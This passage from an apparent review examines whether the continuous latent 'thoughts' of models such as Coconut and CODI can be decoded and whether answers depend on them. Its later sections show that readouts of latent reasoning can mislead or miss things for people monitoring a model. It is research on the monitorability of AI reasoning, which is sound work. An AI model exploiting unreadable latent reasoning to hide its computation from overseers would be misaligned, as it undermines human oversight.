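The simpler of the two readings applies the head to a thought, as if the model were about to write a word there. Hao and colleagues did this for one math word problem and decoded tokens that were intermediate values useful for solving it. They write that the first thought "often corresponds to possible intermediate variables in the calculation".

Training didn't ask for this, but two features of the setup make it less surprising. The model had first learned to write solutions consisting of bare equations, so its hidden state after a question was probably already geared towards producing numbers. And GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its head, as Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, point out. The head's score for a word is therefore the dot product of the thought and that word's embedding:

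score(word) = h · e(word)

A high score for "12" means the next pass will receive an input resembling the embedding of "12", which the network has had plenty of training in using. We couldn't infer this from the head's scores in a model with separate matrices for the embedding and the head.

The published evidence for this reading is thin. The original paper gives no count for "often," and Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) note in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* that it decodes just one thought in one problem. Their own analysis covered more than 1,000 problems.

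Using the first thought, h_i, also limits what the reading can show. GPT-2 computes h_i in an ordinary pass over the question, before it receives any hidden state as input. An intermediate value in h_i suggests that GPT-2 did some arithmetic while processing the question, but it doesn't show that later thoughts continue the calculation, which is the purpose of Coconut's loop.

The word "possible" also matters because a problem can have more than one solution route. If 2 boxes each hold 3 rows of 4 eggs, the total can be found through 2 × 3 = 6 or through 3 × 4 = 12. If the head ranks "12" and "6" highest, the list doesn't show whether the model is following both routes or only one.

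### A search tree from interrupted reasoning

The other reading comes from ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles the team designed to require planning. Each puzzle lists rules about invented categories, such as "Every terpus is a brimpus", and ends with a question such as "Is Tom a lempus or scrompus?" On average, a puzzle has 23 names and 36 links between them, and the shortest path from the person to the correct category is 3.8 links. Different puzzles reuse the same invented names but link them differently.

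A written chain of thought follows one path at a time. A breadth-first search instead checks everything one link from the start, then everything two links away, and so on until it reaches the target. It doesn't commit to one path, so it can't get stuck in a dead end.

Hao and colleagues stopped Coconut after k thoughts and made it continue in words to see which of these its reasoning resembles. In their published example, about someone called Alex, a model trained on written reasoning reached a dead end and made up a rule, "Every yumpus is a rempus". Coconut wrote a path to an irrelevant category with one thought and solved the puzzle with two.

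The team then looked at the probabilities behind the first category that the model named after its thoughts. An invented name takes several tokens, so its probability is a product:

p(name) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × …

After one thought, the candidates were the categories directly linked to Alex, and "lempus" had the highest value, 0.33. After two thoughts, the candidates were one link further away, and "rorpus" had the highest value, 0.87. The path to "rorpus" goes through "grimpus", not "lempus".

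A greedy search would have picked "lempus" and continued from there. The branch through "grimpus" had a probability of no more than 0.33 after one thought, but a category on that branch had 0.87 after two. Hao and colleagues conclude that the first thought kept several branches open and the second narrowed them down. They interpret the probabilities as a value function, an estimate of how likely each category is to lead to the target.

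They report the same pattern across the test set. After one thought, the second and third candidates still had substantial probability, but after two, more of it was on the leading candidate. The estimates were also more accurate for categories close to the end of a path. They argue that postponing a decision helps because the options are easier to judge later. Theoretical work such as *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) studies how training could lead a single thought to hold several paths.

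### Other explanations for the tree

The depth of the tree follows almost automatically from the training format. One ProsQA solution reads "Tom is a terpus. Every terpus is a brimpus. Every brimpus is a lempus." When one thought replaces the first sentence, the remaining text starts with "Every terpus", which names a category one link from Tom. When two thoughts replace the first two sentences, it starts with "Every brimpus", two links away. A model that only tracked how many sentences were missing would therefore name categories at the right depth, whatever its thoughts contained.

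The spread of probabilities isn't strong evidence of parallel search either. If a model can't predict which of four links the solution takes, it minimizes expected loss by giving each a probability of 0.25. Any well-trained language model spreads probability this way when it is uncertain, whether or not it has explored the branches.

It's also unclear how much of the tree comes from the thoughts. Once the model returns to words, it could retrieve Alex's links from the question during its further passes through the network. The probabilities of what it would write next therefore depend on both the question and the thoughts. Applying the head to a single thought is a narrower measurement, but it uses only that vector.

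Dilgren and Wiegreffe add that the analysis of the test set never identifies the leading candidate. In their own experiments, the leading candidate was the model's final answer, which suggests that the model settled early instead of exploring several paths. They also point out that Coconut trains on mixtures of thoughts and written steps until its final stage, so it is unsurprising that it can continue sensibly in words.

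Aswal and colleagues repeated the reading and found the same rising probability of the correct branch in a model that received learned filler tokens as input instead of hidden states. The pattern also may not be stable. It reversed when they trained a version that mixed in data from other training stages with a probability of 0.3, so that probabilities were high after one thought and fell as the number of thoughts grew. According to the documentation for *Coconut*, the code Facebook Research released with the paper, the "analysis experiment" used the same mixing rate, while the standard models trained on one stage at a time. The tree therefore seems to come from a different model than the headline accuracy figures.

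### Pause tokens in place of thoughts

The Coconut paper already contained the best early evidence about where the search takes place. Hao and colleagues trained versions that replaced the continuous thoughts with pause tokens. A pause token's embedding is learned during training and is then the same for every puzzle, so it can't carry a result from one step to the next. The model still gets extra positions to compute at, but no hidden state returns to the first layer.

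The versions that the paper lists one by one fit into a grid. The rows show whether the model learned from written steps that were removed in stages or only from questions and answers. The columns show what came between the question and the answer. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test and training | Continuous thoughts | Pause tokens | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProsQA, in stages | 97.0 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
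| ProsQA, answers only | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.7 |
| GSM8k, in stages | 34.1 | 24.1 | 21.6 |
| GSM8k, answers only | 14.4 | 16.4 | 16.5 |

On ProsQA, training in stages adds about 20 points regardless of what comes between question and answer, and that choice itself hardly affects the score. Thoughts and pause tokens differ by 0.4 points, or two of the 500 test puzzles, and the margins of error (0.3 and 0.8) easily cover the difference. A model trained in stages with nothing in between does almost as well.

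GPT-2 can therefore do whatever search ProsQA requires without passing hidden states from step to step. The pause-token model has to find the right category within its 12 layers. The few words it writes before naming the category, such as "Tom is a", don't depend on which option is correct, so any search must take place mostly while the network processes the question. The search may also be easier than the size of the puzzles suggests, because each question has only two options and even the models trained only on answers get about three quarters right.

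Written reasoning scored only 77.5% on ProsQA, plausibly because it forces the model to commit to a path early, as in the puzzle about Alex. Pause tokens avoid early commitment just as well as continuous thoughts do. The results therefore support the team's claim that postponing a decision helps, but not the further claim that the model uses the delay to search through its continuous thoughts.

Hao and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that the versions without thoughts also did very well on the two logic tests. They conclude that computational capacity may not be the bottleneck there. But elsewhere they describe the tree search as "a fundamental mechanism" behind the improvement from additional thoughts.

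The ablation can't show what Coconut's own thoughts do, because each figure comes from a separately trained model. Coconut could be solving the puzzles with a search, even if the pause-token model solves them without one. A more direct test is to remove the thoughts from a trained Coconut model. Several groups, including Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, found that this leaves ProsQA accuracy almost unchanged.

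In mathematics, by contrast, thoughts do help. On GSM8k they beat pause tokens by 10 points, or about 130 of the 1,319 test problems. The plainest model scores 16.5%. Training in stages without thoughts or pauses adds 5 points, pause tokens add another 2.5, and replacing them with thoughts adds 10 more. Passing hidden states forward therefore seems to improve accuracy here, perhaps because each calculation needs the result of the one before. But it helps only in combination with the written steps. When trained on answers alone, the model with thoughts did slightly worse than the plainest model.

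Later experiments have produced similar results. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reproduced Coconut's accuracy on both tests (34.2% on GSM8k and 96.3% on ProsQA). Aswal and colleagues also retrained the pause-token version and found a gap of about 9 points in mathematics (26.4% against 35.7%) and a much smaller one on ProsQA (95.4% against 98.0%).

The detailed search tree comes from puzzles that the model can solve without continuous thoughts. In mathematics, where continuous thoughts improve accuracy, Hao and colleagues report only one decoded example, from the one thought that the model computes before the loop begins.

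Both readings also come from a very small model. The team tried Coconut on two larger models, with one thought per step, and the gains over answering directly were smaller. GSM8k accuracy rose from 26.0% to 31.7% for Llama 3.2-3B and from 42.2% to 43.6% for Llama 3-8B. The team suggests that extensive training on language may make it harder for larger models to switch to latent reasoning. The team reports no pause-token versions of these models, so some of these gains may come from training in stages.

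## How much of the reasoning can probes recover from continuous thoughts?

Hao and colleagues decoded only one continuous thought in mathematics. Later studies have examined all six thoughts on hundreds of problems, in both Coconut and the related method CODI. On short problems they can often find the intermediate numbers, but it's harder to tell how the model used them.

### How CODI trains its thoughts

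Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, kept Coconut's loop but replaced its staged training with self-distillation, in which the same model plays both teacher and student. As the teacher, it learns to write out a solution. As the student, it produces six continuous thoughts and then answers. The loss has three terms:

L = α · L_teacher + β · L_student + γ · L_KD

The first two losses are for ordinary next-word prediction. The third compares the teacher's and student's hidden states at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:", and penalizes any difference at every layer. The teacher's hidden states there reflect the solution it has just written, so the student must learn to reach similar states without writing anything.

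With CODI's training, GPT-2 scored 43.7% on GSM8k, compared with 34.1% for Coconut and 44.1% for written reasoning. But nothing in CODI's design makes its thoughts more readable than Coconut's, because the third loss term constrains the hidden states at the colon before the answer, not the thoughts.

### Numbers read through the language-model head

Even so, the intermediate results often appear in predictable places. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues studied a CODI model based on Llama-3.2-1B. On three-step problems, they found the two intermediate values in the third and fifth of the model's six thoughts. Applying the head to the thoughts was enough to see them.

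Longer chains are less readable. Liang and Pan, in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), trained CODI on an artificial arithmetic task in which every problem has only one valid solution. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary, the head, attention maps and linear probes revealed the intermediate values in problems with fewer than three steps, but missed the middle values in longer problems. The model also computed the last step at the answer token, after the thoughts, so no probe of the thoughts could have recovered it.

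An informal experiment with CODI, *latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on codi*, used "translators", small trained maps that adjust a hidden state before the head decodes it. Translators trained on ordinary text worked better than those trained on continuous thoughts. Training on thoughts might have been expected to help, since the head itself was never trained on them. The result may mean that thoughts stay close to the vectors for ordinary words, as the post suggests, or that the translators had too little data.

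Finding intermediate values in continuous thoughts isn't good evidence of a special mechanism, because Aswal and colleagues decoded correct values more often from a pause-token model than from CODI.

### A linear map from thoughts to written steps

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* goes further and describes the thoughts as "compressed, faithful representations of reasoning steps". It studies Coconut and CODI versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and uses 1,000 GSM8k problems for its probes. For each written step, it compares the model's last hidden state at the end of the step with the average of a few neighboring thoughts that should correspond to the same step.

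The structural evidence comes from centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of vectors have a similar arrangement:

CKA(Z, C) = ‖ZᵀC‖² / (‖ZᵀZ‖ · ‖CᵀC‖)

Each row of Z is the averaged thought for one problem, and each row of C is the matching hidden state from the written solution, with the mean subtracted from both. A score near 1 means that problems with similar thoughts also have similar hidden states in their written solutions. The paper reports strong alignment, but two problems about eggs would probably have similar vectors in both sets even if the thoughts contained only the question.

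To test whether the thoughts carry the content of the written steps, the researchers trained a linear map from each averaged thought to the hidden state for the written step. Mapping the thoughts raised their cosine similarity to those hidden states by 0.61. When the researchers applied the head directly to the averaged thoughts, its top token was correct 38% of the time, far above random guessing.

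The paper says that the map can "reconstruct textual reasoning steps", but its output is another hidden state, not text. Unchanged thoughts are also a weak baseline. Thoughts and written steps occupy different regions of the space, so a map could gain a lot of similarity just by moving every thought to where written steps usually lie. A fairer baseline would be the average written step, or steps from other problems.

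The map's size is another concern. The 8-billion-parameter models have hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so the map for one of them would have almost 17 million weights. That is easily enough to memorize the steps of 1,000 problems, and the paper describes no separate problems for testing the map.

The causal evidence is mixed. Removing all the thoughts changed only 10.7% of answers. Replacing them with the thoughts from another problem changed 2.5%, whereas replacing a written chain of thought changed 95%. Moving an early thought slightly in the direction that most increased the probability of the correct answer changed 24.1%. This shows that the thought can influence the answer, but not that the edited direction corresponds to a reasoning step.

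### Searching for a complete solution

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for whole solutions instead of single numbers. They trained Coconut and CODI on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, used the output head to list the ten highest-scoring tokens for each vector, and searched the lists for the steps of a known solution. They worked backwards from the answer, checking that the numbers used in each step appeared before its result.

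One problem asks how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the top token was 30 for the second vector, 40 for the fifth and 70 for the seventh. The model computes the seventh vector but doesn't feed it back, because the closing marker comes next. The intermediate results appeared in order, after the loop had begun.

On problems this model answered correctly, the search found the standard solution 54% of the time. Accepting alternative solutions raised this to 65%, and allowing the search to take numbers from the question raised it to 93%. For the other three models, the figure was 65–71% with numbers from the question but only 8–17% without them. Those models' thoughts contain results such as 30 and 40, but usually not the numbers that produced them. They also rarely contain "+" or "×", so the search ignores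 operators.

As a control, the researchers searched the token lists for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one of five such solutions only 2–8% of the time, so the lists aren't long enough to contain just any solution. A harder control would search for wrong calculations that use the same numbers from the question as the real solution, such as 10 × 8 = 80 and 5 × 3 = 15 for the Carmen problem.

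Recovery fell sharply on longer problems. Between two-step and five-step problems, it dropped from 99% to 38% for the GPT-2 version of Coconut and from 85% to 20% for the GPT-2 version of CODI. Some failures came from limits in the search. In one problem, the model seemed to have merged two additions into one, which the list of known solutions didn't include. In another, the search didn't find the result 21, but the tokens "210" and "2100" appeared, so 21 may have been present in a form the search couldn't match.

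The readout can also reveal the kind of mistake a reader would hope to find in a written chain of thought. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she started with. Coconut answered 140 instead of 60. Its vectors contained 40 and then 140, so it had apparently added the allowance instead of subtracting it.

The search needs a known solution, which a person monitoring a model wouldn't have. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore built a second method that starts from the vectors:

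1. Take the highest-scoring whole number for each vector as the result of a step.
2. List the calculations that could produce it from numbers in the question, earlier results and other highly ranked numbers.
3. Change one of the numbers in the question and run the model again. If the result changes as the calculation predicts, the calculation passes. Repeat this for three different changes.
4. Connect the calculations that pass into a solution, working back from the answer.

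In one problem, a vector's top number was 17, which could come from 22 − 5 or from 5 + 22 − 10. The first calculation passed all three tests and the second passed one. A single test can't always tell them apart because, for example, both calculations give 25 if 22 is changed to 30.

The strictest results are therefore the most convincing. On problems that the GPT-2 version of Coconut answered correctly, the method found a solution 93% of the time when each step had to pass one of three tests, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The evaluation covered only 460 problems, chosen so that no number appeared twice and each number was a single token. The method found solutions up to 62 percentage points less often when the model's answer was wrong, so a missing solution could be a sign that the answer is wrong.

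With the larger Llama-3.2-1B in place of GPT-2, the share of verified solutions changed by at most 8 percentage points for CODI but fell by up to 49 for Coconut. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also warn that both methods train on written solutions, which may be why the thoughts resemble them. A model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining might use intermediate states that don't match any words.

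### How one thought could hold several paths

The searches assume that each vector contains one step. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) shows how a thought could instead hold every path of a search at once. The paper treats a ProsQA puzzle as a network of links between categories, with the person in the question as the starting point.

Suppose every category v has its own vector u_v, with length 1 and at right angles to all the others. Let V_c be the set of everything reachable in at most c links, including the starting point. Zhu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can be built so that its thought after c steps is

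t_c = (1/√|V_c|) · Σ_(v in V_c) u_v

where |V_c| is the number of members in the set. The thought is the sum of their vectors, scaled to length 1. The first layer records the two ends of each link. The second layer finds the links that start from a member of the current set and adds the categories they lead to. At the end, the model compares the thought with the two possible answers:

t_c · u_v = 1/√|V_c| if v is in the set, and 0 otherwise

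The number of continuous thoughts needed is at most the network's diameter, which is the length of the longest shortest path between any two categories. The best known method using written steps needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of categories. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a method with fewer written steps exists.

Suppose Tom is a terpus and a yumpus. The first thought is the sum of the vectors for Tom, terpus and yumpus, and each scores 1/√3, or about 0.58. A written step such as "Tom is a terpus" would describe only one of the two branches, which the vector weights equally. A list of all the categories would be accurate, but it would grow with each thought and wouldn't be a step in any one solution. It would also omit the routes, because the sum shows which categories are reachable but not how the search reached them.

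If we know the vector for every category, we can read a superposed thought by calculating each category's score. But the exact formula for this needs at least as many dimensions as categories, and GPT-2 has only 768 dimensions for about 50,000 tokens. Its token vectors must overlap, so a mixture of many of them would be harder to separate.

Zhu and colleagues tested the theory on a two-layer model trained from scratch on ProsQA puzzles, with a dedicated token for each category. It solved nearly all the puzzles, while a same-sized model that reasoned in writing solved about 75%. As the theory predicts, the thoughts had higher scores for reachable categories than for unreachable ones. Among reachable categories, scores were highest for those on the correct path, followed by others at the edge of the search. The researchers suggest that this partly reflects the training, in which the model learns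 to name a category at that distance.

### Evidence that pretrained models don't do this

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues looked for superposition in three kinds of model. The first used Soft Thinking, a method that needs no extra training and feeds back a weighted average of word embeddings:

ẽ = Σ_k p_k · e_k

Here p_k is the probability of token k and e_k is its embedding. Replacing one of these averages with the embedding of the most likely token barely changed the model's hidden states. The states with and without the replacement had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and 0.998 in the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. A thought fed back in this way therefore behaves almost exactly like its most likely token.

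This result doesn't directly apply to Coconut, which feeds back a hidden state instead of an average of word embeddings. There was also little superposition to lose in QwQ-32B, where the weights were on average about as uneven as a mixture of 96% one token and 4% another. The researchers therefore also gave Pythia-1B equal mixtures of random tokens. Its predictions still narrowed sharply in the last layers. This tendency developed gradually across pretraining checkpoints and was absent in an untrained copy.

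The second kind was Coconut itself, fine-tuned from GPT-2 and three other small pretrained models. On ProsQA puzzles with five steps, the head's scores for GPT-2's thoughts favored the final answer from the start. In a model trained on written reasoning, the next correct category scored highest until the last step. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that Coconut finds the answer while processing the question and then copies it from thought to thought. Decoding these thoughts would therefore reveal the answer repeatedly, without the steps that lead to it.

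Only the third kind, small models trained from scratch, showed superposition. The next correct category scored highest, but its neighbors also had substantial probability. Removing the continuous thoughts from a two-layer model lowered its accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. Each puzzle offers two options, so a score far below 50% suggests the model often named neither. Part of the drop may therefore come from putting the model in an unfamiliar situation.

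The theory therefore seems to describe something small models can learn, but not what Coconut's training does to a pretrained model. The evidence against superposition is also limited, because the head shows only alternatives that resemble words. A pretrained model could still keep several paths in directions that don't affect the head's output.

### When a probe does the work itself

A trained probe can report a step that the model never took. Each thought depends on the question, so it may contain the 3 and the 4 from the egg problem. A powerful probe could learn to multiply them and report 12 even if the model never did, because training rewards the probe for producing the right step, wherever the information comes from.

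Using a simple probe reduces but doesn't remove the risk that the probe, rather than the model, computes the result. A linear probe can't multiply two numbers stored separately, but it can add or subtract them. If a thought contained 12 and 5, the probe could output 7 before the model had done the subtraction.

Decoders that write whole solutions can add much more information that wasn't in the latent thought. In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) found that, in their default setup, the model's answers from its latent thoughts were right 47.1% of the time, while solutions decoded from the same thoughts were right 53.2% of the time. They explain that a decoder writing token by token can turn a slightly wrong vector into a well-formed solution, much as the SONAR decoder can compensate for a bad embedding.

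The best control is to train the same probe on the question alone, using hidden states from before the first thought. If this probe recovers "12" as often as the one trained on the thoughts, the thoughts add nothing to what the probe can recover. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* reports no such control for its linear map. The language-model head is fixed, so it can't learn arithmetic from the probe's training data, but its readings still need a baseline.

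| Study | Readout | Controls or checks |
|---|---|---|
| Cywinski and colleagues | Head | Swapped activations between runs to see whether the values mattered |
| *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* | Linear map and head | Unchanged thoughts for the map, random tokens for the head |
| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | Search for known solutions | Solutions to other problems, wrongly answered problems |
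| Dilgren and Wiegreffe | Search without a known solution | Changed numbers in the question, wrongly answered problems |
| Zhu and colleagues | Scores for each category | Unreachable categories, repeated training runs |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | Head | A model with written reasoning, removal of the thoughts |
| Aswal and colleagues | Head | Pause tokens, ordinary GPT-2, a model with written reasoning |

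## Does the answer depend on the steps that probes recover?

A model can compute an intermediate result, store it in a continuous thought where a probe finds it, and still reach its answer without using it. In the egg problem, it might store 12 in a thought but work out 7 from the question, which it can still access while it writes the answer.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe, who recovered whole solutions from continuous thoughts, call that evidence correlational and don't claim that the model uses the solutions they found. In their strictest check, they change a number in the question and see whether the decoded result changes to match. A match shows that the decoded result depends on the question, but not that the model's answer depends on that result. Testing that requires changing the thought itself.

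### Ways to change a thought

| Intervention | What a changed answer suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the thoughts | The model needs something at those positions | The model may never have answered without thoughts in training |
| Add noise | The model uses the vectors | Noise can break the output for unrelated reasons |
| Substitute the average thought | The answer depends on content specific to this problem | The average may not resemble any real thought |
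| Substitute another problem's thoughts | As above, but with realistic vectors | The other thoughts may themselves be wrong |
| Remove the direction a probe reads | The answer depends on what the probe found | Other information may lie along the same direction |
| Change an intermediate value | The answer depends on that value, if it changes to match | Coconut and CODI have no encoder for their thoughts, so the new value has to come from another run |

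Removing a direction is simple arithmetic. If v is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the thought, the edited thought is

h′ = h − (h · v) v

A probe that reads only v then gets the same value for every problem, while the rest of the thought stays as it was.

The choice of intervention can greatly affect the result. Ouali and colleagues tried three on their own model, which generates a compressed solution by denoising and then answers from it. Its accuracy on GSM8k was 55.3% with its own thoughts, 47.4% with the average thought, 40.6% with no thought and 5.9% with thoughts from another question. Testing only the average thought would have suggested that the model hardly needs its thoughts. Thoughts from another question probably reduce accuracy more because the model can rely on the question when a thought is missing or generic, but follows a specific thought even when it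 is wrong.

### Readable values in models that barely need them

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* tests Coconut and CODI most thoroughly. For any pattern found in continuous thoughts, Aswal and colleagues ask whether it also appears in models without the proposed mechanism, whether it holds across tasks and training methods, and whether it contributes to the answer.

They trained separate models for ProsQA and GSM8k, starting from GPT-2 and from Llama-3.2-1B. Besides Coconut and CODI, they trained a pause-token model and a version of Coconut with mixed training stages. For the readouts, they also included the original pretrained models and models trained on written solutions, and ran both with thought positions that neither had been trained to use.

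The search tree on ProsQA fails the first test, since the pause-token model reproduces it. On GSM8k's arithmetic problems, the researchers applied the language-model head to each vector and checked whether the decoded tokens included a correct intermediate value. They also removed all the thoughts from the trained models. The table shows both results, in percent.

| Model | Vectors showing a correct value | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without |
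|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pause tokens | 62.1 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| GPT-2, Coconut | 45.4 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| GPT-2, Coconut with mixed stages | 42.1 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| GPT-2, CODI | 41.5 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Llama, pause tokens | 58.2 | 26.8 | 3.9 |
| Llama, Coconut | 72.5 | 33.2 | 12.1 |
| Llama, Coconut with mixed stages | 9.0 | 51.7 | 49.4 |
| Llama, CODI | 30.2 | 44.6 | 23.5 |

Among the GPT-2 models, the pause-token version shows the most correct values but loses only 5 points without its thoughts, while Coconut shows fewer and loses 28. Among the Llama models, the most accurate one shows the fewest correct values. The original Llama, untrained on the task, solves only 7.7% of the problems but shows a correct value 30.7% of the time, about as often as CODI, so CODI's rate is not impressive on its own.

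CODI's alternating pattern also appears in other models. In the GPT-2 version of CODI, the head decodes correct values on 70–75% of problems at every other position and on less than 1% in between. Earlier work had taken this as a sign that the model alternates between storing and calculating. Coconut alternates too, and so does the GPT-2 model trained only on written solutions (52%, 7%, 41%, 10% and so on). The strict alternation disappears in the Llama version of CODI.

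Aswal and colleagues also report that CODI's thoughts stop following the order of the steps. The first thought shows the first step 64% of the time, but the fifth thought shows the fifth step only 3% of the time. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because GSM8k solutions average only 3.3 steps, so most problems have no fifth step.

### What removing the thoughts does and doesn't show

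Some of the drop in accuracy shown in the table probably comes from the unfamiliar format, so it doesn't prove that arithmetic needs continuous thoughts. Coconut scores 7.7% without thoughts, about half of what GPT-2 reaches when trained on answers alone. The Llama pause-token model's accuracy falls even further without its pause tokens, although these are the same for every problem and contain no results. The model may do useful computation at those positions, or it may simply not have been trained to answer without them.

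The mixed-stage GPT-2 model does better without its thoughts, while the Llama version does slightly worse. Aswal and colleagues conclude that whether a model needs its thoughts depends on the model family as well as the task. The GPT-2 model may improve because it switches to written steps, which remained part of its training mix. Its score of 39.1% without thoughts is close to the 41.9% of the model trained on written reasoning.

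Dilgren and Wiegreffe avoid the problem of format by training models that can answer directly, after written steps or after continuous thoughts. On GSM8k, Coconut's thoughts give almost no advantage over answering directly. The GPT-2 version does 0.3 points worse with them and the Llama version 0.9 points better. CODI does 5.9 points better with its thoughts on GPT-2 but 2.4 points worse on Llama. The Coconut results don't fit well with the 10-point advantage that Hao and colleagues found for continuous thoughts over pause tokens. Learning three modes at once may interfere with learning to use the thoughts, or the direct mode may benefit from training on written steps.

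Dilgren and Wiegreffe also stopped the ordinary Coconut and CODI models early, by inserting the closing marker after zero to five thoughts, and recorded when the answer stopped changing. On ProsQA and the simpler logic test PrOntoQA, the answer was nearly always settled before the first thought, whereas models that reason in writing needed 47–98% of their steps. On GSM8k, all the models needed some of their reasoning, but Coconut and CODI needed a smaller share of it.

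### Tracing the influence of a thought

A model might not need its thoughts and still use them when they are there. Aswal and colleagues looked for this with causal tracing. They ran the model on a problem, then on a second problem with a different answer, and copied selected hidden states from the first run into the second. They measured how far this restored the original output:

indirect effect = 1 − D_patched / D_corrupted

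D is the divergence between a run's word probabilities and those of the original run. A value of 1 means that the copied states fully restore the original output, and 0 means that they have no effect.

On ProsQA, copying the thoughts restored essentially nothing in the GPT-2 models, while copying all the hidden states of the question removed about 90% of the divergence in Coconut. On GSM8k, copying single thoughts had small effects, but copying all of them restored more than copying the question did in both Coconut and CODI. With Llama, this held only for CODI. Copying all of Coconut's thoughts restored almost nothing, even though removing them had lowered its accuracy by 21 points. This suggests the Llama version of Coconut depends more on the thought positions than on their content.

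The team also split each thought into a part shared by every problem at that position, a part shared by all the thoughts on one problem, and a remainder. In the GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI, removing the remainder hurt arithmetic most, and keeping only the remainder hurt very little. An intermediate result is specific to one step of one problem, so it would have to be in the remainder. This is some of the best evidence that these thoughts carry intermediate results, though it doesn't show what those results are.

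### Influence in a few directions

The paper's last intervention looks for the directions in which a thought affects the answer most. For each thought position, the researchers computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the thought, which is the direction of change that would alter the loss fastest. They did this for many problems and kept the main directions B that together accounted for 95% of the gradients' energy, their total squared length. They then scaled that part of the thought up or down:

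h′ = h + (α − 1) B Bᵀ h

At α = 0 this removes the part, and at α = 100 it makes the part a hundred times larger.

For Coconut on GPT-2, about 12 of 768 directions were enough on ProsQA and 127 on GSM8k. On GSM8k, removing these directions hurt arithmetic, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. On ProsQA, removing them made no difference, but strongly amplifying them changed many more answers than amplifying random ones did. Aswal and colleagues conclude that influence is "graded rather than binary", so a thought that seems to have no effect on the answer may still have a small one.

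The arithmetic result supports this well. The ProsQA result is less convincing evidence of ordinary use, because the sensitive part normally makes up only 2.6% of a thought's length. At α = 100, that part is 2.6 times as long as the whole original thought, which never happens in practice. The ProsQA result does show that the direction of the push matters more than its size, since a random set of 12 directions would contain about 12.5% of the thought's length and so receive a larger push at the same α.

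The thoughts also change little on ProsQA. For the GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI, copying the previous thought predicted the next one about as well as any map the team fitted. This agrees with Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' finding that Coconut carries the answer from thought to thought. In arithmetic, the GPT-2 thoughts changed, but those of Llama's Coconut hardly did. In one decoded example, the Llama thoughts ended up repeating the same numbers. This may help explain that model's 72.5% in the table, since a repeated correct value counts again at every position.

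In this study, the GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI use something in their thoughts for arithmetic, and this influence is concentrated in relatively few directions. Nobody has shown what those directions mean. The paper also links stable directions to weak influence, but only in the GPT-2 models.

### Does the answer follow a changed number?

Ouali and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the model's answer depends on its thoughts. They paired each of 824 GSM8k questions with a copy that changed one number. For the egg problem, the copy might have 3 rows of 6 eggs. The model solved the copy, and the researchers inserted its thoughts from that run into a run on the original question. The model should then answer 13 if it relies on the inserted thoughts, or 7 if it relies on the question.

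All the models were based on Llama-3.2-1B. When a model that reasons in writing received the twin's correct steps, it gave the twin's answer 97% of the time. CODI did so 32% of the time and Coconut 7%. This comparison puts the latent models at a slight disadvantage because their thoughts about the twin may be wrong. On pairs where the model could solve both questions without interference, the rates rose to 68% for CODI but only 19% for Coconut.

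For pairs where the changed number altered an intermediate value, the researchers also read the inserted thoughts with the language-model head or, for their own model, a trained decoder. The table gives percentages of pairs and includes PCCoT, which refines all its thoughts in parallel.

| Model | Readout shows the twin's values | Answer is the twin's | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 44.7 | 8.9 | 6.4 |
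| CODI | 24.8 | 40.3 | 16.1 |
| PCCoT | 32.7 | 34.9 | 13.5 |
| Ouali and colleagues' model, first stage | 81.0 | 44.1 | 40.5 |

Coconut is the most readable of the three older methods here and the least faithful. When its thoughts visibly contain the twin's values, its answer follows the twin only about one time in seven, so the readout would mislead someone monitoring the model. CODI's answer follows the twin fairly often, but in about 60% of those cases the head doesn't show the twin's values, so someone monitoring the model would miss them.

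The new model does better in both respects, but its answer still differs from the twin's on about half of the pairs where the decoded thought shows the twin's values. According to the paper, this is mostly because the thought contains errors after the changed value.

### Thoughts that make no difference, and shortcuts

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* tests four larger models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. The researchers trained them on PrOntoQA to reason either in Coconut's continuous thoughts or in writing, then swapped the reasoning between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Swapping continuous thoughts barely affected Llama 3 8B's accuracy (60.9% before, 61.0% after) and changed 18% of its answers. Swapping written reasoning lowered its accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4% and changed 53% of its answers. The other three models showed the same contrast.

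This result is less damning than the paper suggests. The models had learned to use continuous thoughts only on logic puzzles, which barely need them, and MMLU mostly tests knowledge, so the thoughts may have contained nothing relevant to swap.

The same paper reports an experiment close to removing a probe's direction. The researchers trained linear probes to detect a persona, then made the smallest change to the hidden states that would change the probe's classification. This raised the share of answers with the intended persona from 26% to 100% when applied to Llama 3 8B's written reasoning, but only from 3% to 3.75% when applied to Coconut's thoughts. However, a persona isn't a reasoning step, and there were only five thoughts to edit. No published study appears to have removed the direction for a particular intermediate value, such as the 12 in the egg problem.

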